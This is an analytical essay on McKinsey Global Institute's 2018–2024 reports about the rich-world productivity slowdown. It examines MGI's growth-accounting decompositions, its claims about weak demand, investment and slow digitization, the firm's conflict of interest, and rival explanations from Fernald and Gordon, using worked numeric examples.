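# McKinsey Global Institute's productivity reports, 2018–2024: weak demand, slow digital adoption and the expected gains from AI

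## The productivity slowdown and the three reports

Labour productivity is the inflation-adjusted value of what an economy produces per hour worked. In most rich countries it has grown more slowly since about 2005 than in the decade before, even as smartphones and cloud computing spread. Economists often call this the productivity puzzle, and they disagree about its cause.

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey & Company, published three reports on the productivity slowdown between 2018 and 2024. MGI attributed the slowdown to the end of an earlier technology boom, weak demand and investment after the 2008 financial crisis, and digital tools that had not yet spread through the economy. It expected digitization to help revive growth. MGI uses "digitization" to mean digital assets, digital processes and digitally equipped workers, and in 2018 it also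 included automation and AI.

### Output per hour and what lies behind it

Suppose the staff of a furniture workshop work 1,000 hours in a year and add $50,000 of value to the timber they buy, so their labour productivity is $50 an hour. The workshop owns machines and software worth $100,000, so its capital intensity, the capital available per hour worked, is $100. The next year, hours and prices stay the same, the owner adds $6,000 of equipment, and value added rises to $51,500. Productivity has grown by 3 percent and capital intensity by 6 percent.

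Growth accounting splits that 3 percent into parts. It multiplies the growth in capital intensity by capital's share of income, here one third, which gives 2 percentage points. The staff are the same people with the same skills, so labour quality adds nothing. The remaining percentage point is total factor productivity (TFP). It may come from a better layout of the shop floor or fewer spoiled table legs, but it also includes any error in the other numbers, because TFP is calculated as the remainder. Capital includes equipment that raises workers' output, such as a builder's crane or an office worker's laptop, but *Investing in productivity growth* (Mischke, Bradley and colleagues, 2024) explains that it also includes intangibles such as software and research.

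Capital intensity can also rise because hours worked fall. If the workshop cut its hours to 900 and kept its original equipment, capital per hour would rise by 11 percent. Something similar happened across the United States in the financial crisis, when hours worked fell sharply, which is partly why Mischke and colleagues exclude 2007–12 from their comparisons.

The line between capital and TFP also depends partly on bookkeeping. When a new computer costs the same as the old one and runs twice as fast, a statistician can count it as more capital, or as the same amount of capital, in which case the gain appears in TFP. For their worldwide comparisons, Mischke and colleagues use data from the Conference Board, a business research organisation that counts much of this kind of improvement as capital. They acknowledge that TFP plays a larger role in other data sets.

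Small differences in these growth rates matter because they compound. Output of $50 an hour grows to about $96 after thirty years at 2.2 percent a year, but to about $76 at 1.4 percent. Productivity doubles in 32 years at the higher rate and in 50 years at the lower one.

Whether workers see the money is a separate matter. In the long run pay and productivity move closely together, though not perfectly, according to Atkins, White and colleagues (2023), in *Rekindling US productivity for a new era*. Their own American figures show how loose the link can get. From 1948 to the start of the 1970s real hourly compensation grew by 3.0 percent a year and productivity by 2.8 percent. From 2005 to 2019 compensation grew by 0.7 percent, half the rate of productivity. (Part of that gap may come from the price index: they adjust pay by consumer prices, which housing and healthcare costs heavily influence.)

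Atkins and colleagues give the standard reason to doubt that the slowdown is a statistical illusion, caused by official figures that struggle to capture improvements in quality. Statisticians have always missed some of these improvements, so mismeasurement could explain a slowdown only if they were missing more than before. Atkins and colleagues cite several researchers who looked for such an increase in the United States and found none large enough to account for the slowdown since 2005.

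### MGI, its method and its money

McKinsey set up the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) in 1990 to provide what the institute calls a fact base for business leaders and policy makers. According to MGI's *About us*, McKinsey senior partners lead the institute, a council of other senior partners helps shape its research agenda, and consultants from McKinsey's offices work on its project teams. Academic economists, some of them Nobel laureates, advise it.

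MGI calls its method "micro-to-macro": it studies particular industries and companies, then uses the findings to explain the national totals. Chris Bradley, an MGI director who co-wrote the 2024 report, explained the reasoning in an interview that McKinsey published about the report. He said that productivity growth is concentrated in particular industries at particular times, as when big American retailers modernised their supply chains in the 1990s. If he is right, national averages alone will not reveal the cause of a slowdown, and a consultancy with contacts in every industry has an advantage in looking for it.

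Those contacts also raise a worry about conflict of interest. McKinsey sells digital transformation, which means helping companies rebuild around software, data and AI. It has publicised being named a "Leader" in such services in a 2025 ranking by the market research company Forrester, and Bradley said in the same interview that much of the firm's work is improving clients' performance through technology, training and reorganisation. So when MGI finds that companies have been slow to digitize and would gain a great deal by catching up, it is describing demand for its parent's services. *Consulting Think Tanks* (2018), an article in the International Sociological Association's magazine Global Dialogue, raised the concern about consultancies' research institutes in general. Its subtitle asked whether they are a tool for marketing or for hegemony, and it identified MGI as probably the most cited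 of them.

MGI says that McKinsey's partners pay for all of its research, that no business, government or other institution commissions it, and that MGI's own directors and partners make the editorial decisions. It also publishes the results for free. This is a good answer to the charge that a client could buy a conclusion, but a weaker one to the worry about McKinsey's own interests, since the partners who pay for the research also profit from the firm's consulting.

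The slowdown figures in the three reports come largely from public statistics, and an outsider can recompute them. The estimates of what digitization could add depend much more on MGI's own judgement, and the firm has a commercial stake in them. This doesn't make any particular number wrong, but it suggests that these estimates need the closest scrutiny.

### Three reports in six years

The series grew out of a March 2017 discussion paper, *The productivity puzzle: A closer look at the United States*. According to McKinsey Global Institute's *New insights into the slowdown in US productivity growth*, the paper identified six characteristics of the American slowdown. Its starting point was that economists had offered competing explanations without reaching a consensus, while American productivity growth had nearly turned negative in 2016.

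Remes, Manyika and colleagues extended that work from one country to seven (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States) in *Solving the productivity puzzle*, published in February 2018. They combined national statistics with studies of individual industries, concentrating on the years between the early 2000s and the mid-2010s. Their main claim was that productivity growth had slowed because three waves coincided: the fading of the 1990s productivity boom, the aftereffects of the financial crisis, and a digitization that was under way but had not yet brought its benefits. Weak demand was a large part of their explanation, because companies that doubt they can sell more have little reason to invest. They were hopeful about the next decade and estimated that productivity could grow by 2 percent a year or more if demand recovered and digital tools spread.

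The second report, published in February 2023, covered only the United States. Charles Atkins, Olivia White and four co-authors used official data going back to 1948, and in most cases stopped at 2019 so that the swings of the pandemic would not distort the long-run pattern. They focused more on the variation behind the average than on why the average had fallen. Productivity in the 25 states they class as lagging fell from 83 percent of the level in the seven leading states in 2007 to 72 percent in 2019. Over the same period, Seattle went from being 16 percent more productive than other cities to 38 percent more productive.

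Productivity differed between states mainly because firms in the same sector were more productive in some states than in others. The mix of sectors accounted for little of the gap in levels between states and none of the difference in growth. McKinsey therefore recommended getting more out of existing technology, investing in intangibles and skills, and fitting policy to particular places. It estimated that returning to the long-run growth rate would yield $10 trillion in additional GDP by 2030.

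*Investing in productivity growth*, published in March 2024, has the widest scope of the three, covering 125 economies from 1997 to 2022. Its first author, Jan Mischke, also worked on the 2018 report, and its co-author Olivia White worked on the 2023 one. Much of the 2024 report concerns poorer countries, where productivity often improved. Weighted by population, the median economy's output per worker rose from about $7,000 to $41,000, a figure that depends heavily on China and India.

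Among rich countries, Mischke and colleagues examined the United States, Japan and the five largest economies of Western Europe in detail. They traced nearly all of the slowdown to two causes. A burst of manufacturing gains from cheaper computing power and offshoring ran out, and investment fell across many sectors after the financial crisis and stayed low. Digitization did not fill the gap as expected, and in their account its effect did not spread beyond the information and communications technology sector. They thought investment in digitization, automation and AI could still set off new growth.

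The reports' emphasis therefore moved from demand in 2018 to investment in 2024. The two explanations overlap, since weak demand is one reason companies invest less, but they point to somewhat different policies.

### How large the slowdown was

Each report opens with its own measure of the problem.

| Report | Coverage | Periods compared | Productivity growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
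| Remes and colleagues (2018) | Average of five countries: France, Germany, Sweden, the United Kingdom, the United States | 2000–04; 2010–14 | 2.4 percent; 0.5 percent |
| Atkins and colleagues (2023) | US nonfarm business | 1948–2019; 2005–19 | 2.2 percent; 1.4 percent |
| Mischke and colleagues (2024) | Advanced economies, all sectors | 1997–2002; 2002–07; 2012–22 | 2.2 percent; 1.6 percent; under 1 percent |

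Most of the difference between the 1.9-point slowdown in the first report and the 0.8-point slowdown in the second, shown in the last column, comes from the choice of years, so it doesn't show that the slowdown shrank. The 2018 report compares the tail of a boom with the years just after a deep recession, which is close to the largest contrast the data allow. In the 2023 report, a slow period is compared with a 71-year average that includes it. Excluding those fourteen years raises the earlier rate to about 2.4 percent and the gap to a full percentage point. Measured against the boom decade of 1995 to 2005 alone, when American productivity grew by about 3 percent a year on the same data, the gap is 1.6 points, double the 0.8 in the report.

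Murray (2017), in *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?*, a report for the Centre for the Study of Living Standards in Ottawa, found that productivity growth in the American business sector fell by 1.9 percentage points between 1995–2004 and 2004–15. The 2018 report gives the same figure, but this is a coincidence, because its figure is an average for five countries over different years. Murray's figure is more usefully compared with the one in the 2023 report, since both describe American business after the boom. The two differ by more than a factor of two, largely due to their baselines: Murray starts from the boom, and Atkins and colleagues start from 1948.

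The reports also differ in coverage. The nonfarm business sector, which made up 87 percent of American GDP in 2021, leaves out government and farming because reliable productivity data for them are lacking. The 2024 figures cover the whole economy and come from the Conference Board, whose numbers are comparable across countries, whereas the 2023 report relies mainly on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Mischke and colleagues warn in a footnote that, for these reasons, their numbers may not match those in other MGI reports. Japan is in the 2024 average but not the 2018 one. The five-country average leaves out Italy and Spain, where growth was sluggish all along; including them would have made the fall look smaller.

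The last years in each series need to be read with some care. The 2024 report covers the pandemic, when lockdowns and reopenings caused large swings in output and hours, and it gives less weight to those years. Productivity growth in the advanced economies was 0.8 percent a year in 2012–16 and 1.0 percent in 2016–22, a difference too small to call a recovery.

The 2024 measure is the most informative of the three about timing because one of its periods ends just before the financial crisis. By then, growth had already fallen by 0.6 percentage points, roughly half of the whole decline. Growth slowed in all three rich regions that Mischke and colleagues report separately. Between 1997–2002 and 2002–07, it fell from 2.6 to 1.9 percent in North America, from 1.5 to 1.1 percent in Western Europe, and from 2.4 to 2.1 percent in the advanced economies of Asia. Because the slowdown began before the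 crisis, the crisis and the weak demand that followed can explain only part of it.

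## Growth accounting: how much of the slowdown was put down to weak demand

To put a number on weak demand, MGI had to split the slowdown into pieces and then decide what had caused each piece. Growth accounting does only the first job. The technical appendix to the 2018 report uses the standard equation:

growth in output per hour = α × growth in capital per hour + (1 − α) × growth in labour quality + TFP growth

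Here α is capital's share of income, the one third in the furniture workshop example. Demand does not appear in the equation. If customers stop buying and the workshop's owner puts off a new saw, the effect is counted under capital. If the owner keeps on staff who have too little to do, output per hour falls and the loss is counted under TFP. Other causes could produce the same entries, so anyone using the equation has to identify the causes by other means.

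The equation weights capital by its share of income, which is right only if doubling all inputs doubles output and firms can readily swap capital for labour. Mischke and colleagues concede that both assumptions look doubtful in an economy that relies increasingly on software and research.

### Sizing the waves in 2018

In their 2018 report, Remes, Manyika and colleagues explained the slowdown sector by sector. National productivity growth is roughly the sum of growth in each sector, weighted by the sector's size, plus a "mix effect" when work moves between more and less productive sectors. A fall in the national rate can therefore be traced to particular sectors. They assigned whole sectors and periods to one of their first two waves, either the fading of the 1990s boom or the aftereffects of the crisis. For example, they counted the slowdown in finance, real estate and construction as an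 aftereffect of the crisis.

Suppose construction had added 0.2 percentage points a year to national growth in 2000–04 and nothing in 2010–14. The method would attribute all 0.2 points to the crisis, including any part that came from slow planning permission or a shortage of skilled builders. It shows where growth fell, but it can't test whether the crisis was responsible, because it assumes this from the start.

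On average across the five countries, this procedure attributed 0.8 points of the 1.9-point fall to the fading boom and 0.9 points to the crisis, leaving 0.2 points unexplained. MGI did not estimate the effect of the third wave, digitization. *Solving the Productivity Puzzle* (Remes, Mischke and Krishnan, 2018), a journal version of the research, describes digital disruption as bringing "lags and transition costs" before its benefits, so any such costs are included in the other three figures. The journal abstract attributes the full 1.9 points to the first two waves, omitting the unexplained 0.2 points.

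There is no separate estimate for weak demand. The 0.9 points attributed to the crisis wave also include the effect of uncertainty, so that figure, a little under half of the fall, is best read as an upper limit on what the 2018 report attributed to weak demand.

The two waves account for nearly equal shares of the five-country average fall only because the average includes the United States. Without it, the average fall is about 1.4 points instead of 1.9, and the crisis accounts for about twice as much of it as the fading boom does. These averages imply that the American fall was more than twice the average of the other four countries, and that the end of the boom contributed more to it than the crisis did. That is plausible, since the United States had pulled ahead of Europe after 1995 and had a larger boom to lose. "Half technology, half crisis" is therefore an average of two different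 patterns, and describes neither the United States nor the European countries very well.

In Germany, MGI's estimate of the crisis effect is larger than the entire fall in productivity growth, so something else must have been pushing growth up at the same time. The unexplained parts are also large in individual countries. They average only 0.2 because errors in different directions partly cancel, not because the method fits each country closely, and I would not rely on the second digit of any country estimate.

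The choice of years makes the United States look more unusual than it was. In *Why is productivity slowing down?*, Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues (2021) compared the years after 2005 with the whole preceding decade in five advanced economies and found slowdowns of between 0.8 and 1.8 points. On that kind of comparison, growth fell by about 1.6 points in the United States and slightly more in Britain. Goldin and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to lower contributions from TFP and capital deepening, but this breakdown doesn't show how much weak demand contributed to either.

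### The 2024 recalculation

Six years later, Mischke and colleagues repeated the analysis with different countries, years and categories. They used EU KLEMS, a database of growth accounts by industry, to compare 1997–2007 with 2012–19 in the seven rich countries they examined in detail. This time they started with the terms of the growth accounting equation and then looked for causes.

The end of two waves of manufacturing gains and slower growth in capital per worker together explain roughly 90 percent of the productivity slowdown in the United States and all of it in Germany. They account for 110 percent of the slowdown in the United Kingdom and 140 percent in Japan, because other factors raised growth there and partly offset the decline.

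| | United States | Western Europe | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Productivity growth in electronics manufacturing, 1997–2007 and 2012–19 | 24.0 percent; 5.4 percent | 8.9 percent; 2.4 percent | 12.6 percent; 3.7 percent |
| Productivity growth in other manufacturing, same periods | 3.7 percent; 0.6 percent | 3.0 percent; 1.3 percent | 1.8 percent; 1.4 percent |
| National growth lost to weaker investment outside manufacturing | 0.5 points | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

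The first manufacturing wave came from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Suppose a factory sells the same number of chips at the same price as last year, but each chip is 25 percent faster. Its revenue has not changed, yet statisticians who adjust fully for quality record 25 percent more real output. Much of the 24 percent annual growth of American electronics makers came from this adjustment. When performance per dollar began to improve more slowly, their measured productivity growth collapsed, although their value added in current dollars kept growing at a fairly stable rate.

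Electronics makes up only 1 to 2 percent of American employment and value added. But a sector with 1.5 percent of value added takes almost 0.3 points off national growth when its own growth falls by 18.6 points, and Mischke and colleagues put its share of the national slowdown at about 20 percent. Weak demand is a poor explanation for this part, given how steady the sector's growth was in current dollars. (Some of the earlier boom may have been a measurement error. Mischke and colleagues cite work by Robert Feenstra and co-authors, who argue that changes in tariffs and in the terms of trade led statisticians to overstate American gains before the crisis.)

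Offshoring and automation drove the second wave. Hours worked in American manufacturing fell by 2.4 percent a year in 1997–2007, then rose by 0.9 percent a year in 2012–19. The contribution from growth in the capital stock barely changed, from 0.9 points a year in the first period to 0.8 in the second, but the contribution from capital per hour fell from 1.8 points to 0.4. Nearly all of that drop came from the change in hours. Manufacturers stopped shedding workers, so a similar pace of investment raised the amount of equipment per worker more slowly. In the United Kingdom, a 3.7 percent annual decline in manufacturing hours also turned into slight growth. In France and Japan, hours kept falling, but more slowly.

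In American manufacturing, capital deepening fell mostly for reasons other than lower investment, which matters for judging how much of the slowdown came from weak demand.

Mischke and colleagues attribute 30 to 50 percent of the overall slowdown to weaker investment outside manufacturing, which they find in almost every sector. Most of the weakness was in tangible capital such as buildings and machines. American companies' tangible investment was worth 22 percent of gross value added in 1997 but only 14 percent in 2019, while the European share dropped from 25 percent to 17. Investment in intangibles rose by 4 percentage points in the United States, to 16 percent, and by 2 points in Europe, to 12 percent, offsetting half of the American decline and a quarter of the European one.

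Mischke and colleagues estimate that US GDP per person in 2022 would have been about $5,000 higher without the manufacturing slowdown, and about $4,500 higher if growth in capital per worker had not slowed. The two figures overlap because capital per worker in manufacturing counts towards both.

The demand explanation does not fit France, where manufacturing and investment together explain only about 40 percent of the slowdown. Slower growth in capital per worker played no relevant part there, and TFP accounts for the whole fall. The explanation fits Spain and Italy only in part. Weaker growth in capital per worker lowered productivity growth by 0.4 percentage points in Spain and 0.5 in Italy, about what one would expect from weak demand after a severe crisis. Yet overall productivity growth did not slow in either country, because TFP growth rose.

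### From falling investment to weak demand

The 2024 decomposition has no entry for demand either. Mischke and colleagues infer its role from when investment fell. Net investment as a share of GDP dipped in most of the economies they studied when the dot-com bubble burst in the early 2000s, and fell much further during the financial crisis. By 2019 none of them had returned to its pre-crisis rate. Because each slump coincided with a crisis, they conclude that the crises most likely caused the slumps by weakening demand and making the outlook uncertain.

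They offer two explanations for how a recession that ended years ago could still be holding investment down. One is hysteresis, in which an economic condition persists after its original cause has gone. A company that cancels a new plant in 2009 may have lost the engineers and the customers for it by 2013. The other is secular stagnation, an idea they take from the economist Lawrence Summers. On this view, ageing, inequality and capital flowing in from emerging economies create more saving than companies want to invest, so demand, interest rates and investment all stay low for a long time.

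Mischke and colleagues also use timing to play down regulation. Investment fell steeply, suddenly and across most sectors, whereas regulation tends to change gradually and in particular industries. This is a fair argument against regulation as the main cause, but it is less useful for separating weak demand from tighter credit, which arrived at the same time. They accept that stricter banking rules may have contributed. The early-2000s dip is also ambiguous. It followed the end of a technology boom, so companies may have cut back because they had run out of profitable uses for computers.

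### Did the slowdown come first?

That last possibility is central to the main rival explanation. The economist John Fernald and several co-authors argue that American productivity growth slowed before the crisis because the exceptional gains from information technology ran out. In their account, TFP growth dropped in the mid-2000s, with the sharpest falls in industries that produce information technology or use it heavily. Measured TFP also falls when workers and machines are idle, so Fernald adjusts for how intensively companies use them to avoid mistaking a recession for a technological slowdown.

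If American productivity growth was already slowing from 2004 to 2007, weak demand is an unlikely cause, because house prices and credit were booming and unemployment fell below 5 percent. Hysteresis, meaning lasting damage from the crisis, can't explain a slowdown that began before it. Secular stagnation could in principle explain the earlier slowdown, but that argument would no longer depend on the crisis.

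Growth accounting for the United States gives a similar result. Murray reports that official estimates attribute 60 to 65 percent of the slowdown after 2004 to TFP and the remaining 35 to 40 percent to capital and labour quality.

Even the capital part may not be independent evidence of weak investment. In the long run, companies tend to keep their capital in a fairly steady proportion to their output, so capital per hour grows at the same rate as output per hour. If that rate is g and labour quality is unchanged, the growth-accounting equation becomes g = αg + TFP growth, so g = TFP growth ÷ (1 − α). If α is one third and TFP growth falls by 1 percentage point, productivity growth falls by 1.5 points. A growth accountant will attribute 1 point to TFP and 0.5 to capital, even though companies invested less only because technical progress slowed.

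So even if only TFP growth had slowed, growth accounting would attribute about a third of the total slowdown to capital, close to what Murray reports. Outside manufacturing, Mischke and colleagues attribute 30 to 50 percent to capital. Only the part above a third needs a separate cause, such as weak demand. The calculation describes the long run and may not hold exactly over the seven years after a deep recession, but it suggests that attributing the whole investment shortfall to weak demand overstates the role of demand.

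MGI partly agrees with Fernald. The fading technology boom is the first of its three waves, and Mischke and colleagues also show American manufacturing slowing before 2007. They disagree with him about the period after the crisis, when growth in the advanced economies fell again. *Solving the productivity puzzle*, a Project Syndicate article setting out MGI's view, says the solution lies in "understanding economic interactions, rather than identifying a single culprit". Mischke and colleagues describe one such interaction as a cycle in which productivity raises incomes, incomes raise demand, demand encourages investment, and investment raises productivity. A shock to any part of the cycle can slow the rest.

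The cycle is plausible, but it makes the shares harder to defend. If slower technical progress reduces demand and weak demand reduces investment, the same lost growth could be attributed to either wave, and the split depends on where the analyst starts. In 2024, Mischke and colleagues made the split less clear by treating 1997–2007 as a single period. This averages the fast years with the slower ones that followed, so their decomposition can't show how much each item had already weakened before the crisis.

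The end of the 2010s provided a partial test of the demand explanation. American unemployment was near a fifty-year low, so demand was no longer obviously weak, yet productivity grew by only 0.9 percent in 2018 and 1.6 percent in 2019. Mischke and colleagues judge this too little to count as a new acceleration. The result is still consistent with hysteresis, in which the damage from weak demand outlasts the recovery. But if weak productivity growth is compatible with both weak and strong demand, the demand explanation is very hard to refute, and MGI's expectation that the drag from the crisis can be reversed is harder to support.

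## Sector studies, company comparisons and surveys

For the 2018 research, Remes, Mischke and Krishnan drew on McKinsey's own industry expertise in six sectors: cars, technology, retail, electric power, tourism and finance. Their account of weak demand is much more specific than one based on growth accounting could be, but harder for an outsider to check. The six sectors leave out healthcare and construction, two large employers with low productivity.

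### How weak demand lowers output per hour

Weak demand affects productivity most directly through investment. According to a column on the 2018 findings at VoxEU, a website where economists summarise research, companies had low demand and ample spare capacity, so they had no reason to invest more. Yet employment was growing unusually fast. Managers can reverse a hiring decision more easily than the construction of a plant, which may be why they hired first. Adding little equipment while increasing hours worked holds down capital per hour.

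MGI supported the investment claim with a survey of companies. Among those raising their investment budgets, 47 percent said demand was the reason. Of all respondents, 38 percent gave risk aversion as the main reason for passing up attractive investments. The first figure fits the demand explanation, but it describes companies that were expanding, whose reasons may differ from those of the companies that cut back after 2008. The second fits less well, because managers who turned down projects they considered attractive presumably expected customers for them and held back out of caution.

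Companies can also lose economies of scale when demand falls. Suppose a bank needs 60 employees to run its branches and computer systems however much it lends, and another 40 whose work rises and falls with lending. If lending drops by 20 percent, the bank can let 8 people go. It then does 80 percent of its former business with 92 percent of its former staff, so output per employee falls by 13 percent. Remes, Manyika and colleagues found this pattern in banking and in electric utilities, where the grid needs maintenance crews even if customers use less power.

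Scale effects of this kind should reverse when business recovers. If business stays flat, productivity stays low but stops falling, so these effects can explain a few years of weak productivity growth better than a decade of it. Banks were also lending at an unsustainable pace before 2008, so some of the productivity they later lost would not have lasted anyway. In electricity, more efficient appliances and buildings also reduce demand, and a stronger economy won't undo that.

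The remaining channel is a slower shift towards higher-value goods, which Remes, Manyika and colleagues found in cars and retail. A shop assistant needs no more time to shelve a $20 bottle of wine than an $8 one, and a premium car may take only slightly more labour to build than a basic one. When customers trade up, value added per hour rises without anyone working differently. Stagnant incomes slow this shift, so it adds less to productivity growth. The effect is real but depends heavily on how statisticians divide a higher price between better quality and inflation.

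### Online retail as a test case

MGI's evidence on digitization also came from the sector studies. Retail is the clearest case because customers can buy the same goods online or in shops. Krishnan, Mischke and Remes (2018) report in *Is the Solow Paradox back?* that online sales were twice as productive as sales in shops but made up only about 10 percent of the total in the United States and Western Europe. MGI estimated that the move online added about 0.5 percentage points a year to retail productivity growth.

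A simple example shows where a number of that size could come from. A retailer makes 100 sales in 100 hours, all in shops. If 10 of those sales move online and take half as long, the retailer needs 90 hours in the shops and 5 online, or 95 in all, so productivity rises by 5.3 percent. If online sales gain one percentage point of market share a year, that shift takes ten years and adds roughly 0.5 percent to productivity annually.

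The calculation assumes that the shops cut their hours in proportion to their sales. Often they can't, because a half-empty shop still needs somebody at the till. If shop hours stay at 100, the retailer uses 105 hours for the same 100 sales, and productivity falls by almost 5 percent. Mischke and colleagues likewise argue in their 2024 report that running both online and physical channels gives customers more choice but raises productivity only when companies scale back or close the physical ones.

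Krishnan and colleagues cite a survey result as further evidence of such transition costs. Companies in the middle of a digital transformation said that their own digital products had taken 17 percent of the market share of their core products or services. This helps explain why a manager might hesitate, since the company pays for a new product and wins fewer new customers than its digital sales suggest. The result is less informative about national productivity, because a sale that moves from a company's shop to its website doesn't change output. Any productivity gain from the move depends on how many hours of work the company saves.

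Even where the shift to online retail goes smoothly, it adds little to national productivity growth. In an economy where retail makes up 6 percent of output, half a point of extra growth in retail adds 0.03 points to the national rate. Mischke and colleagues report that productivity growth in American retail and wholesale slowed from 3.3 percent a year in 1997–2007 to 1.4 percent in 2012–19. The shift online therefore fell far short of replacing the growth the sector had lost.

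### How far digital tools had spread

Outside retail, MGI relied mostly on broad measures of adoption. Its best-known estimates are that Europe had reached 12 percent of its "digital potential" and the United States 18 percent. These come from an index of digitization. Atkins and colleagues, who use the American version, describe it as 27 indicators covering digital assets, digital usage and digital workers. MGI converted the index into a percentage by treating the level of the most digitized sectors as the potential of the whole economy.

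This standard is demanding because it treats a builder or a nursing home as underperforming to the extent that it differs from a software company, although construction and nursing care may never need as much software. The 18 percent therefore measures how far the United States was from the leading sectors, not the share of available productivity gains it had achieved. A higher score also did not go with a smaller slowdown, since the United States scored higher than Europe but its productivity growth fell by more in the 2018 comparison.

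Krishnan and colleagues report that companies surveyed by McKinsey said they had automated or digitized less than a third of their core operations and less than a third of their products and services. In carmaking, engineers' hours count against productivity as soon as they start work on a new technology, but sales can come much later. In 2016 only about 1 percent of new vehicles had even basic partly autonomous driving. A year later, eight of the ten largest manufacturers had announced plans for highly autonomous cars by 2025.

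Atkins and colleagues cite an MGI survey in which companies reported that digital transformations failed five times as often as they succeeded, which implies a success rate of about one in six.

MGI found that earlier technologies took between 8 and 28 years to reach 90 percent adoption. The range supports the claim that delay is normal, but it is too wide to test that claim well, since a technology launched in 2007 would fit whether it reached 90 percent in 2015 or in 2035. Adoption is also only part of diffusion, because a firm can buy a program years before its staff change how they work.

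### Sector and firm comparisons in the United States

If digital tools raise productivity, it should grow faster in sectors that use more of them. Atkins and colleagues report a correlation of roughly 70 percent between digitization and productivity growth across 17 American sectors. The information sector, which includes software and telecommunications, is high on both measures, while accommodation and food services are low on both. Mining is an exception, since it has digitized little but its productivity has grown fast because of new methods of extracting natural gas.

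A correlation of 0.7 means that differences in digitization statistically account for about half of the variation in growth. But with only 17 sectors, one or two unusual ones can change the result considerably, and if the sectors were a random sample, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.9. The information sector may be unusual because it makes digital products as well as using them, so its growth is weak evidence of whether software helps businesses that only use it, such as hotels.

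A bigger problem is that the index measures digitization in 2015, while the growth figures run from 1989 to 2019, so most of the growth came before the digitization that is supposed to explain it. Sectors that were already growing fast may have had more money to spend on computers. Or a third factor, such as foreign competition or a well-educated workforce, may have encouraged both growth and digitization. Even a perfect correlation between sectors wouldn't explain a slowdown over time, because highly digitized sectors could grow faster than the others in both good decades and bad ones.

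Atkins and colleagues found even wider gaps within sectors. Leading American manufacturers, at the 90th percentile of their narrow industry, are 5.4 times as productive as laggards at the 10th, and in semiconductors the ratio is 38. (According to a footnote, the firms are ranked by productivity growth, but "growth" is probably a slip because 5.4 is a ratio of levels.) Leading firms also invest 2.6 times as much in technology and other intangibles.

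Some of the gap in these ratios is surely what laggards could gain by copying the leaders, but some reflects differences in what companies do and what they can charge. A chip company that designs processors and pays another firm to make them will have far higher value added per hour than one that assembles cheap components, and the assembler can't close that gap by buying better software. High prices also raise value added, whether they reflect a better product or a lack of competitors.

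The timing is harder to reconcile with the diffusion account. If productivity slowed because laggards stopped keeping up, the gap between leading firms and laggards should have widened most after about 2005. In manufacturing, the gap was 25 percent wider in 2019 than in 1989. But most of the widening came before 2000, largely while American productivity was accelerating, so a wide gap can evidently coexist with fast growth.

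Atkins and colleagues found that between 1989 and 2019 the rate at which new firms entered the market fell by 29 percent, and the rate at which workers moved between jobs and firms fell by 31 percent. These declines could explain why weak firms now survive longer, and they would slow the spread of good methods, whether digital or not. Their cause is still in dispute.

### The second Solow paradox

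In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Krishnan and colleagues see digitization as the second round of this "Solow paradox" and take encouragement from how the first one ended. In the 1990s, chips improved rapidly, and large retailers and wholesalers such as Walmart and McKesson used computers to reorganise their supply chains and distribution centres, which forced their competitors to respond. These sectors employed so many people that the gains showed up in the national figures. Cheaper equipment then set off an investment boom in other sectors, including telecommunications and securities trading.

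By 2024, nothing similar had happened outside the information and communications technology (ICT) sector. Even there, Mischke and colleagues found that productivity growth had slowed, from 6.7 to 5.0 percent a year in the United States, from 5.1 to 2.7 percent in Western Europe and from 1.9 to 0.5 percent in Japan. They infer from each sector's growth that digitization had a weak effect elsewhere. They did not directly measure what digital tools contributed, so growth might have been even lower without them. They consider three explanations.

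The explanation they find most convincing is delay. Electricity and computers each took decades to raise productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have made this idea more precise with the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology lowers measured productivity before raising it. Suppose the staff of the furniture workshop spend 50 of their 1,000 hours learning to use design software. Output falls from $50,000 to $47,500, and productivity from $50 an hour to $47.50. The workshop has gained a valuable skill, but statisticians don't count it as output. When the software later saves time, productivity rises above $50 an hour, but the training hours that made this possible were counted in an earlier year.

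The J-curve can explain a dip in productivity, but to explain a long slump, uncounted investment would have to keep rising. If staff spend 50 hours on training every year, productivity stays at $47.50 rather than continuing to fall. To keep growth one percentage point lower for ten years, uncounted investment would have to take up another percentage point of working hours each year, reaching an extra tenth of all working time. Some companies may have come close to that, but it seems a lot for a whole economy, particularly one in which, by MGI's own account, most firms had barely begun to digitize.

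Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, offers the less hopeful explanation that recent innovations are less transformative than earlier ones. He argues that the big gains from computers in business, such as replacing paper files and typewriters, had mostly arrived by the mid-2000s. If he is right, laggards will gain something by catching up, but the economy won't repeat its productivity growth of the 1990s. Mischke and colleagues reply mainly with estimates of what digital technology and AI could add in future, which don't address Gordon's claim about past innovations.

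Finance is one of the most digitized American sectors, so slow adoption does not easily explain why its productivity growth fell from 2.8 percent a year in 1997–2007 to slightly below zero in 2012–19. The fall seems to fit Gordon's view better than the view that gains will come as the technology spreads. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the same years include the aftermath of a banking crisis, and Atkins and colleagues, using different data and counting from 2005, place finance among the faster-growing sectors. Productivity growth in professional services rose from 1.0 to 1.6 percent, which mildly supports the second view.

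The third explanation is mismeasurement. When a free map on a phone replaces a paper one, recorded output falls by the price of the paper map even though the traveller is better off. Mischke and colleagues conclude from the available research that such errors might explain up to 10 percent of the slowdown, or about 0.1 percentage points.

### Fewer than a hundred firms

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) returned to the role of individual companies in *The power of one* (May 2025), which covers 8,300 large firms in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Fewer than 100 firms, about 1 percent of the sample, produced two-thirds of its productivity growth. MGI calls these firms Standouts. Most firms made some positive contribution. Growth came in bursts, as companies found new ways to create value and then expanded them. One of MGI's examples is Apple's move into services.

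Standout firms can account for all of a sector's productivity growth. McKinsey's *Productivity standouts and stragglers* reports that productivity in the American computer sector grew by 8 percent between 2011 and 2019. Standout firms contributed 8.1 percentage points, and the other firms together subtracted slightly. A share above 100 percent is possible because some firms' losses cancel others' gains, which also makes the two-thirds figure look more dramatic than it would if every firm had grown. Hindsight inflates that figure further because the standouts were chosen for having contributed the most, and some of them will have been lucky as well as large.

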